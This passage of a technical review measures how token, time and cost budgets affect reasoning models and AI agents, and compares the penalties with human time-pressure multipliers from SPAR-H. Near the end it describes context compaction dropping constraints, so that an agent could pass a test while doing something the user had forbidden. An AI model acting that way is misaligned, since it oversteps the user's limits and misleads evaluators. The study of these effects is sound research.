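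Accuracy often falls at large budgets, even though longer reasoning rarely spoils an answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of these declines to a selection effect. Many accuracy curves leave out a chain once it has finished. A model usually gets through easy problems quickly and answers them correctly, so at larger budgets the curve covers mostly hard ones.

**Example – accuracy falls while answers improve**

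Ten chains are running at 1,000 tokens, and seven would give a correct answer if stopped there. Five of those seven finish before 2,000 tokens. Of the five chains still running at 2,000 tokens, two would have answered correctly if stopped at 1,000, and three would if stopped at 2,000.

Accuracy among running chains has fallen from 70% to 60%, although no chain has lost a correct answer and one has gained one.

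Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects with an identity:

change in accuracy = change within the remaining chains + change in which chains remain

In the example, the five remaining chains improve from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 points. Losing the easy problems lowers the starting accuracy from 70% to 40%, a loss of 30 points. The net change is −10 points.

They applied this to MATH-500 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens:

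| | Accuracy of running chains | Within the same chains | Which chains remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | −8.3 points | +8.5 points | −16.8 points |
| 7-billion-parameter model | −4.4 points | +20.0 points | −24.4 points |

The same chains also improved on average in four other models and on a harder set of olympiad problems. In a run with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the gain was 7.9 points, but the confidence interval included zero. These tests cover only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so losses could still be larger on the factual questions where the audit found more reversals.

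The selection effect also makes short chains look better than they are, such as those that Qwen3-8B finished within 512 tokens. To measure the penalty for a shorter budget, an experimenter has to compare the same problems across budgets, including those whose chains have already finished.

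## Does a model lose less when it knows its limit or has been trained for it?

Most experiments so far cut a model off without telling it there was a limit, so it could not adapt as a crew with a known deadline can. Because the model doesn't know the limit, *ThinkJev* (2026) can take the unfinished reasoning for every smaller budget from a single chain.

Stating the limit in the prompt has reduced the loss very little. Training the model to work within a limit has helped a good deal more, though it doesn't remove the loss.

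### Telling the model its limit

Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with written instructions on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. The instructions specified a maximum number of tokens, a maximum number of steps (about 100 tokens each), or only whether to think for a short or a long time.

| Method | Runs that kept to the limit | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% |
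| Token limit in the prompt, enforced by budget forcing | 100% | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% |
| Short or long thinking | 50% | 36.7% |
| Budget forcing alone | 100% | 56.7% |

These percentages come from only five runs per method, or two for the short and long instructions, so 40% means two runs out of five. The accuracy column also makes budget forcing look better than it should, because its best score came from prolonging the reasoning. The evidence on length is clearer. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that their model could not reliably count tokens, even after being trained to. When they limited the number of steps, it wrote either a few long steps or many short ones, and the total length stayed about the same.

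Later models did little better. In a test on grade-school maths problems in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when prompted to use 256, and 735 when prompted to use 1,024. Quadrupling the request lengthened the reasoning by only 70%, and accuracy stayed flat. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a similar test with budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 was prompted to take the budget very seriously and finish within 100 tokens of it, but it did not keep to the budgets, and its accuracy did not correlate with them.

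A token limit stated in the prompt helps a model less than a clock helps an operator, because the operator can see how much time remains while the model must keep its own count. A running display of the tokens remaining might work better, but Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 were tested with the budget only in the prompt.

### Training a model to fit a length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. They added "Think for n tokens" to each maths problem, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for their first version, L1-Exact, was:

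reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |tokens requested − tokens used|

If the prompt specifies 1,000 tokens and the model uses 1,500, a correct answer scores 0.85 and a wrong one −0.15. A correct answer scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the right length only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens, so accuracy still matters most.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum:

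reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (limit − tokens used) + 0.5)

Here α sets how much each token counts, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer that uses the whole limit scores 0.5, a shorter one scores higher, and one that runs slightly over still scores above 0.

Aggarwal and Welleck report that L1's average length was within about 3% of the target on maths problems. Responses that were too long and too short cancel out in that average, but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18% for L1-Exact. On subjects outside L1's training, the average was off by 20–40%, still less than Qwen3-8B's 69% overshoot at 256 tokens.

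With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the model it was trained from did under budget forcing. Each time the budget was halved, L1's accuracy also fell about a third less than that model's. L1 seems to adjust partly by leaving out checking and self-correction, as words associated with them were about half as common in its 512-token outputs as in its 4,096-token ones.

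Much of L1's improvement over budget forcing may come from practice at writing short chains rather than from the number in the prompt. The model under budget forcing had trained with room for 24,000 tokens, while L1 had trained with no more than about 4,000. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained the same model with a 4,000-token limit and no length instructions, and it scored about a point higher than L1-Exact.

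### Training a model to answer from unfinished work

In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use software that ends the reasoning at a set point and gives the answer its own allowance, much like the split-budget repair for Qwen3-8B. The prompt does not mention the budget. During training, every attempt had up to 1,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer, so the model was trained under the same kind of cutoff.

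They started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as L1. To find out what the training had improved, they also had one version write the reasoning and the other write the answer. The results on AIME 2024 were:

| Reasoning by | Answer by | 500 + 1,000 tokens | 1,000 + 1,000 | 2,000 + 1,000 | 3,000 + 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Trained | Original | 3.5% | 7.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
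| Original | Trained | 10.8% | 14.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| Trained | Trained | 13.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% | 27.9% |

The top row is an ordinary forced answer. Without a tight limit, the original model scored 41.0% and the trained one 35.0%. At the smallest budget, the original lost 38.9 points and the trained model lost 21.5. Six points of that 17.4-point difference come from the trained model's lower starting score, but the trained model still scored higher at every budget in the table.

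At the smallest budget, most of the improvement came from the answering stage. Replacing only the answering model added 8.7 points, compared with 1.4 for replacing only the reasoning model. The answer allowance at that budget is twice the reasoning allowance, so the trained model may have learned to finish some of its reasoning in the answer, after the cutoff. Xu and colleagues found that its answers to AIME problems became slightly longer as the reasoning budget shrank, which fits this explanation.

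Training made a larger difference in programming. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, a 14-billion-parameter model scored below 10% with budgets under 4,000 tokens, even with a separate allowance for the answer. After training, it scored 37.3% with 1,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer. Without a limit, the trained model scored 58.4% and the original 58.1%, so here training did not lower the unlimited score. The trained model still lost 21 points under the tight budget. On AIME problems, which were not part of its training, it fell from 70.6% to 17.9%.

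Other developers have since used and modified these methods. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger model with both of L1's rewards and budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *Star Elastic* (2026) starts from the budget control in NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano models, which also ends the reasoning at a limit and forces an answer. It uses one variant of a model to reason and another to answer, on the grounds that the two stages make different demands on computation. The mixed rows in the table above support treating the stages separately.

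### Interrupting a model partway through

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied limits that arrive while a model is already reasoning. They let each model finish a chain of reasoning, then went back and interrupted it at points from 10% to 90% of its length. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small 1.2 on grade-school maths, MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench.

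There were two ways of limiting time:

- An immediate stop closed the reasoning and made the model answer. In a stricter version, the software also started the answer in the required format.
- A request to hurry added a message to the reasoning about the user's "limited time", but left the model free to continue for as long as it needed.

The model received a general warning at the start that the user might interrupt, but was not told when.

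After an immediate stop, accuracy was generally lower the earlier the stop came. Most of the loss was on problems of medium difficulty. Accuracy fell almost not at all on problems with the shortest chains, and the models failed many of the problems with the longest chains even without a stop.

Wu and colleagues also found that when models were stopped early on AIME and LiveCodeBench, their reasoning leaked into their answers, which grew to as much as ten times their usual length. The stricter format shortened the answers in maths but reduced accuracy. It had little effect in programming, where the models often continued their reasoning in code comments.

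**Example – an answer before the working**

Qwen3-1.7B was given a problem in which Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. It had to give Caroline's age while it was still working out what "times older" means. It first answered 12, which a user who needed the answer at once would have acted on, then set out the steps and reached the correct answer, 24.

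Leakage matters more when the limit is a deadline. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), Qwen3-8B had about two seconds to respond, but with reasoning turned on it took between 12.5 and 90.9 seconds. Its decisions were better than those it made without reasoning, but they all arrived too late, so the system used a fallback.

Requests to hurry did little harm on the easier maths problems. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, however, they reduced accuracy by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues attribute most of this to what they call panic, when a model closes its reasoning almost immediately after the message. They count a case as panic if the model uses less than 1% of its remaining token allowance before it stops. With 30,000 tokens left, that would be fewer than 300. The rates for gpt-oss-20b were:

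| Point of interruption | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the chain | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Doubling the threshold to 2% changes the AIME rates by less than half a point. It is less certain how much of the harm is due to panic. Wu and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy to panic in one place and over 90% of the new errors in another.

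Panic rates also vary widely between models. The rate was 52.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 30.7% for the smaller gpt-oss model, so a larger model does not necessarily panic less. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, it was only 3.8% at the 30% point. Asking a model to be concise in advance did not prepare it for an interruption. When Wu and colleagues used a prompting method that keeps reasoning steps brief from the start, Qwen3-8B's rate rose to 13.1%, and its answers after an immediate stop were still 1.4 times their normal length on AIME and 6.3 times on LiveCodeBench.

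The study describes a third failure, self-doubt, in which a model questions or ignores a correction to the problem. The largest loss it reports, up to 60%, comes from these corrections rather than from time limits.

### Is a request to hurry lost time or stress?

A request to hurry doesn't reduce the number of tokens available, so the SPAR-H rule for feeling rushed would count it as stress. But panic does harm by shortening the chain of reasoning, so the model answers before its reasoning is finished, as it would if it were cut off.

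One gpt-oss example looks more like a slip. The problem asks for the chance that a lottery player has won the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. The model had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that only one wins the grand prize. After the request to hurry, it divided 1/210 by 115/210 and wrote 1/105 instead of 1/115, even though it had plenty of tokens left. A single case proves little, because the model might have made the same slip without the request.

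A fairer test would compare forced answers with requests to hurry, made at the same point on the same problems. If answers after panic were as accurate as forced answers, the missing reasoning would explain the whole loss. Any further drop in accuracy would come from the message itself. Wu and colleagues trace most of the loss to early closing, so a request to hurry probably does harm mainly by leading the model to cut its own reasoning short.

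This also complicates measurements of forced answers, because the message that ends the reasoning often mentions time. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", points out that the standard stop phrase in the Qwen3 technical report refers to limited time. *REChart* (2026) uses "Time is up." A drop in accuracy after such a message could come from both the missing tokens and the wording. As a control, *Entertain, then Cancel* includes a cap that adds only the marker closing the chain. Comparing it with the cap that uses the stop phrase separates the effect of the wording from the effect of cutting the reasoning short.

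### Why low effort is not a short budget

Muennighoff and colleagues tried telling a model to think for a short or long time. The effort setting on many current models is similar, except that developers train the models to respond to it. At low effort, a model normally writes a shorter chain of reasoning, ends it on its own and answers, whereas a truncated chain stops before its conclusion.

The effort setting can also change the model's input. In gpt-oss, it changes the system prompt, the general instructions that come before the user's question. *Entertain, then Cancel* therefore treats effort levels as different modes and draws conclusions about the amount of reasoning only from tests that keep the instructions the same.

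*S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about images, video and other material, shows that the mode can affect accuracy even when a model generates no reasoning. It compares models with thinking turned off and with the thinking prompt followed by an empty reasoning chain, so neither condition generates reasoning tokens. For Qwen3.8-27B, the thinking prompt adds a line that sets the effort, and for the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma models it adds a flag. With the thinking prompt, these models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video.

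Suppose a model writes 4,000 tokens on a problem at high effort and 800 at low effort. A limit of 1,000 tokens gives a budget ratio of 0.25 at high effort and 1.25 at low effort. The low-effort chain fits within the limit, so in SPAR-H terms any extra errors count toward its base error rate. The available-time factor would apply to it only if the limit fell to about 800 tokens or less.

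## What do budget limits do in long tasks with many steps?

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search or a command line, to work on a task. It reasons briefly, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits its work or reaches a limit. The limit therefore has to cover the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

An unfinished reasoning chain changes nothing outside the model's own text, but an agent stopped after 20 of 30 steps has already carried out those 20. Some of that work may be useful as it stands, or it may leave a system half changed.

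### What the limit counts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the British government. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* lists the limits that evaluators set on turns (the agent's steps), tokens, time and spending, and these limits are not interchangeable.

Token counts rise quickly because the model normally rereads the history of the task at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 20,000 tokens long after 20 steps, but the model has read about 190,000 tokens in total. After 40 steps it has read about 780,000. If a token budget counts this reading, halving it therefore removes only about 30% of the steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens together, which is partly why its budgets are in the millions.

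The same spending cap allows far more tokens with some models than with others. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $10 would buy about 12 million tokens with either Opus model and 840 million with DeepSeek.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, cap tool calls instead of tokens. They argue that a search agent's calls determine how much outside information it can gather, and that it is often impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance for a task with many steps.

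### Scores at different limits

AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported ten runs by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, each limited to 100 million tokens. The model completed all 32 steps in three runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

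AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested finished the simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens. In the April tests, Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as its budget reached 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used data from a newer version of the model and found that its average score levelled off within the limit, high but short of full completion.

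They also raised the limits on five other benchmarks, two of which involve no tools:

| Benchmark | Upper end of usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
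| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions, no tools) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems and varies a good deal between models.

A tight budget can still limit coding agents, despite the small gains on the two coding benchmarks. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%, but does not say whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Most of that gain must have come at budgets below the usual limits in the table.

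In these experiments, McFadyen and colleagues ran each agent only with the largest budget, so it had no chance to plan for a smaller one. They calculated the scores at smaller budgets from records of when each agent first reached its best score. Agents could also submit up to 999 answers, and one correct answer was enough, so scores could not fall as the budget grew. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

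On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, so the first million tokens added far more than the tenth. In a note on measuring ability, the research non-profit METR (2026) draws the curve of score against budget as flattening sooner for agents than for humans. If that is right, an agent should lose less of its score than a person would when the budget is halved. METR presents the difference as a judgement about most current tasks, which could change.

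### Which tasks a limit cuts off

For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human would need. The number of tokens was roughly proportional to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

This is closer to SPAR-H's "time required" than natural chain length is, because it is based on the least that any observed agent needed. An evaluator can also use it to roughly estimate the requirement before a run, although AISI warns that individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

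A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, which AISI keeps low so that results remain comparable over time. Of the six tasks estimated to take over eight hours, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under this limit. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

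Removing a limit does not always help, because a run may fail when the model lacks the ability. In a comparison of models rather than budgets, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's newer and harder range, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

Averaged over many tasks, an agent's success rate rises smoothly with its token budget, as accuracy does when models are forced to answer maths problems early. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* looks at tasks individually and finds that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed on any one task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success on that task therefore stays low until the budget reaches that range, climbs across it and then levels off. This curve is closer than the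 average one to SPAR-H's division between adequate and inadequate time.

### Showing an agent what it has left

Stating a token limit in the prompt did little for reasoning models, which had to keep their own count. Liu and colleagues gave search agents a running display instead. After every tool call, their Budget Tracker shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web:

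| Limit on calls to each tool | Display | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 |

The agent did as well with the display and 10 calls as it did with 100 calls and no display. At the same limit, the agent with the display opened nearly twice as many pages as the agent without it, but made only slightly more searches.

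The gain of 2.5 points is modest, and the display may not explain all of it, because Budget Tracker also starts with advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels. The scores are also noisy. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added only half a search on average, so it probably did not cause the whole rise from 10.5% to 12.6%.

Cutting the limit from 100 calls to 10 hardly changed the failure rate here, which rose from 87.4% to 89.7%. The agent made only about 14 searches when allowed 100, so the actual cut in searches was much less than tenfold.

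### FrontierMath Erdős

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures drawn from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The research organisation Epoch AI released the benchmark in September 2026. An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

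GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 under these rules, and four other models solved none. Across all of Epoch's attempts, including later ones with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
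| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the later attempts varied in budget and set-up, and that some problems got more attempts than others, so the rise from two to five does not measure the effect of a larger budget.

A pricing mistake lets us separate some of these effects. OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs using the rates for an older model that cost about half as much. Attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. In the same run, the agent solved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom exclude that solution from the score. This single run, with one attempt per problem, therefore produced two solutions within $300 and three within about $550.

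Even this comparison is imperfect, because the agent could check its remaining budget and saw the wrong figure. The budget tool showed about $140 left when the agent had really spent $300. An agent with a true limit of $300 might have worked faster or stopped exploring sooner.

The first attempt at Problem 548 failed after spending at least $545, and a later one succeeded for $363. Luck or a change in the agent's set-up must explain the later success, since it needed no extra money. Problem 571 cost $617 to solve, more than the first run allowed, so that success could be due either to the larger budget or to luck or a changed set-up.

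The blogger joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that many shorter attempts can match the performance of one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget this way worked best on questions answered without tools and worst on tasks where the agent builds on earlier changes. Someone diagnosing a fault in a running plant can't start again, so a single attempt is the fairer test for comparing models with human operators.

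The costs for problem 74 show roughly how a budget might affect one task. A limit of $100 would have allowed two of the six solutions, $200 would have allowed four, and $300 all six. For problem 126, $150 would have allowed none and $250 all four. The agent might have worked differently under those limits, but the costs fit a rise in solutions over a limited range of budgets better than a jump at a single threshold.

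Of the benchmark's 68 problems, 63 remained unsolved at every budget Epoch AI tried, so they don't show how budget affects results. At least some of them can be solved, though. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems, including those outside Epoch, had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026.

### When a task needs little reasoning

Machine translation is a useful contrast to long tasks because the model produces its answer in one step and may need little reasoning to do so. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, tested 12 reasoning models on literary, medical and other texts. For most of the models, software prompted the model to finish reasoning at about 95% of the budget and ended the reasoning at the limit. Another language model then scored the translations from 0 to 100.

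For general-purpose models, quality rose slightly between no reasoning and about 100 tokens, then stayed nearly flat up to 2,000. A limit of 100 tokens could do almost no harm even if it were a small fraction of the natural chain length.

Larger reasoning budgets did help translation in two cases. First, models trained on sentences containing metaphors translated similar sentences better as the budget rose from 100 to about 500 tokens, after which they stopped using more. On a different literary test, the same models kept using extra tokens, but their translations did not consistently improve. Second, reasoning helped models revise their own drafts. With no reasoning budget, most medium-sized models left the draft about as good as before or made it worse, while with 500 or 1,000 tokens they clearly improved it.

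Some agent tasks need only a small budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents that attack computer systems with agents that defend them. It finds that success in attack rises steadily with spending, while the strongest models come close to their best defensive scores within about 20 tool calls.

### No result, a partial result or an unsafe state

The closest match to "inadequate time" in SPAR-H is an agent that reaches its limit without a usable result. In FrontierMath Erdős, a nearly complete proof earns no more credit than a blank answer.

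A partial result is harder to classify because the failure rate depends on how the analyst defines the task. If the task is to finish The Last Ones, Mythos Preview failed in 70% of its April runs. If each of the 32 steps counts separately, it missed 31% of them. SPAR-H gives a probability for one specified task, so the 70% figure is the closer match. An analyst could treat each step as a task, but would then need to know the time available for each step, which an overall token limit does not specify.

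The third possibility is that the agent stops with the system in a worse state than before it started.

**Example – two plans stopped after one step**

An agent has to rename a file that a website uses. It can rename the file and then update the website, or it can make a copy with the new name, update the website and delete the original.

If the limit ends the work after one step, the first plan leaves the website pointing to a file that no longer exists. The second leaves an unnecessary copy, but the website still works. A test that checks only whether the agent finished would give both plans zero.

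Human operators face a similar problem with the relief valve in the steam generator accident. The crew opens it for a good reason, but it becomes dangerous if they can't complete the sequence by closing it. Analysts use SPAR-H to estimate the chance that the crew fails to stop the leak in time, and the wider risk model to calculate what the leak then does to the plant. An agent's failure rate also needs to be paired with an estimate of the consequences, because a limit may be harmless at one point in a task and damaging at the next.

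McFadyen and colleagues score successful submissions and completed milestones, but neither measure shows whether a stopped agent has left damage behind. In a simulated attack, a higher milestone score can even mean more damage, since an attacker who completes 22 of 32 steps has failed at the task but may already have done harm.

A limit can also create this risk without stopping the agent. When the history becomes too long for a model to read at once, the software may replace earlier steps with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues did this when the history exceeded 130,000 tokens. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines how such summaries can drop side constraints, such as an instruction not to delete a file without permission. The agent could then finish within its budget and pass the test while doing something the user had forbidden.

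## How do the measured penalties compare with the human multipliers?

The comparison needs three quantities. Let b be the token budget, T the tokens the task requires, f₀ the failure rate with ample budget, and f the failure rate under the limit. Then:

budget ratio = b ÷ T

failure ratio = f ÷ f₀

odds ratio = [f ÷ (1 − f)] ÷ [f₀ ÷ (1 − f₀)]

If a model normally fails on 20% of problems, its failure ratio cannot exceed five, because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%. A tenfold increase in its odds of failure, from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 2.5, would raise its failure rate to 71%.

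| Base failure rate | Rate × 10 | Odds × 10, as a failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (SPAR-H, action) | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 1% (SPAR-H, diagnosis) | 10% | 9.2% |
| 6.9% | 69% | 43% |
| 20% | Impossible | 71% |

At the human base rates, the SPAR-H penalty for barely adequate time is an odds ratio of 11 for diagnosis and 10.1 for action. A model with an odds ratio of about ten therefore has roughly the same penalty as a human operator, even if its failure rate only doubles.

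### The closest match

The 2005 SPAR-H manual defines barely adequate time for diagnosis as two thirds of the average time needed. One experiment by Nie and colleagues used a token cap close to that fraction. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B used 744 tokens on average under a cap of 2,048 and got 93.1% right. Under a cap of 512 tokens, which is 0.69 of that average, it got 56.9% right.

failure ratio = 43.1 ÷ 6.9 = 6.2

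odds ratio = (43.1 ÷ 56.9) ÷ (6.9 ÷ 93.1) = 10.2

Multiplying the model's normal odds of failure by ten gives a predicted failure rate of 42.6%, half a point from the measured rate. The agreement is closer than the evidence deserves. Sampling error alone would allow an odds ratio anywhere between about 8 and 13, and the marking matters more than that:

| Treatment of chains that reach 512 tokens | Failure rate | Odds ratio |
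|---|---|---|
| Model probably gets up to 32 extra tokens to state an answer | 34.8% | 7.2 |
| Software searches the text for a number | 43.1% | 10.2 |
| Every unfinished chain fails | 63.0% | About 20 |

The first row comes from a second run, which scored 65.2%. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to a change of random seed, but their models always output the most likely next token, so the seed should have had little effect. One of their scripts lets a model write up to 32 more tokens after it reaches the limit. The second run averaged 17 more tokens per problem, roughly what that script would add.

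The average of 744 tokens is also too low, because about 7% of the chains reached the 2,048-token cap. If those chains would have averaged 4,000 tokens without the cap, the true average is about 885 and the budget ratio is 0.58. The cap does not affect the median, which is 540 tokens and gives a ratio of 0.95.

The baseline is also a problem, because its cap of 2,048 tokens is 2.75 times the average, which counts as expansive time in SPAR-H if we ignore the 30-minute condition. A fair comparison with the factor of ten would use a baseline cap near 744 tokens. The model would probably fail more often at that cap than at 2,048, so the odds ratio would be lower than 10.2.

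A second model helps with this. Nie and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, with a short extra pass to obtain an answer from unfinished chains:

| Cap (tokens) | Cap ÷ average length (378) | Accuracy | Chains needing the extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.68 | 19.9% | 85.2% |
| 512 | 1.35 | 59.6% | 13.0% |
| 1,024 | 2.7 | 63.8% | 1.4% |

The failure rate rises from 36.2% to 80.1% when the token budget is cut from 1,024 to 256. The failure ratio is only 2.2 because the model already fails often at 1,024 tokens, but the odds ratio is 7.1. The odds ratio is 5.9 against the 512-token baseline, which is nearer to nominal time. These figures also depend on the average length, which the paper elsewhere gives as 447 tokens, making 256 tokens a budget ratio of 0.57.

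Two small models on one test had odds ratios for failure of about 6 to 10 when capped near two thirds of the average length, similar to the human multipliers of 5 to 11 in HRA methods. But doubling one model's cap from 512 to 1,024 tokens reduced its odds of failure by only about 16%, whereas SPAR-H reduces the human error rate tenfold for extra time.

### Is 0.1 a plausible figure for people?

SPAR-H's error probability of 0.1 at two thirds of the average time looked low in the earlier example, in which crews' times followed a normal distribution. A skewed distribution could give a different result.

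Suppose that the times different crews need follow a lognormal distribution, so that the logarithms of the times are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Most crews then finish fairly close to the middle and a few take much longer. If the average is m:

P(time needed > 2m/3) = Φ((ln 1.5 − σ²/2) ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The σ²/2 is there because slow crews pull the average above the median.

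| σ | About two thirds of crews are within this factor of the median | Crews that run out of time | Share of their usual time crews could take if only 10% were to run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 93% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 71% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 46% | 31% |

None of these comes near 10%. The spread alone would give 10% only if σ were about 2.85, which would make the average time 58 times the median. Faster work under pressure or overestimated times could explain the 10% only if the effect were at least twofold.

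Boring and Blackman traced the figure to a THERP table, which suggests another explanation. In SPAR-H, 30 minutes is enough time on average, but in the table it is the time by which 99% of crews have finished. A lognormal distribution through the table's entries for 20 minutes (10% failures) and 30 minutes (1%) has σ of about 0.39 and an average of about 13 minutes. The 20 minutes given in SPAR-H as two thirds of the average would then be one and a half times the average. If crews had only two thirds of the 13-minute average, a little under nine minutes, about 80% of them would run out of time.

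This is only a reconstruction, and the curve fits the rest of the table badly. It predicts about two failures in 100,000 after an hour, whereas THERP lists one in 1,000. Still, the reconstruction shows how a sensible figure could have been assigned to the wrong amount of time.

The model's result is closer to the lognormal calculation than to SPAR-H. At 512 tokens, 62.6% of Qwen3-8B's chains were unfinished by Nie and colleagues' criterion, which counts a chain as finished only if it used less than 95% of the budget. If we count every chain that stopped before the limit as finished, 58.7% were unfinished. Neither share would stand out in the table above.

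The chain lengths themselves don't fit a lognormal curve well, though. If they were lognormal, their mean of 744 tokens and median of 540 would imply a σ of 0.8, and about 18% of chains would finish within 256 tokens. Only 1.4% did, and some chains were extremely long.

The model and the SPAR-H crew have similar multipliers but very different probabilities of failure, 0.43 for the model and 0.1 for the crew. The multipliers may be similar partly by luck.

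### The other studies

The remaining experiments do not cluster around ten:

| Limit | Model and test | Budget ÷ average use | Failure rate, ample → limited | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap, 512 tokens | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.69 | 6.9% → 43.1% | 6.2 | 10 |
| Hard cap, 256 tokens | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.34 | 6.9% → 82.0% | 12 | 61 |
| Hard cap, 1,024 tokens | Phi-4-reasoning, basic maths | 0.17 | 27.8% → 46.5% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
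| Hard cap, 1,024 tokens | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, basic maths | 0.15 | 30.5% → 55.7% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Forced answer, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | Not known | 9.8% → 25.8% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Forced answer, 1,500 tokens | Seven models, multiple choice | Not known | 23.1% → 28.3% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
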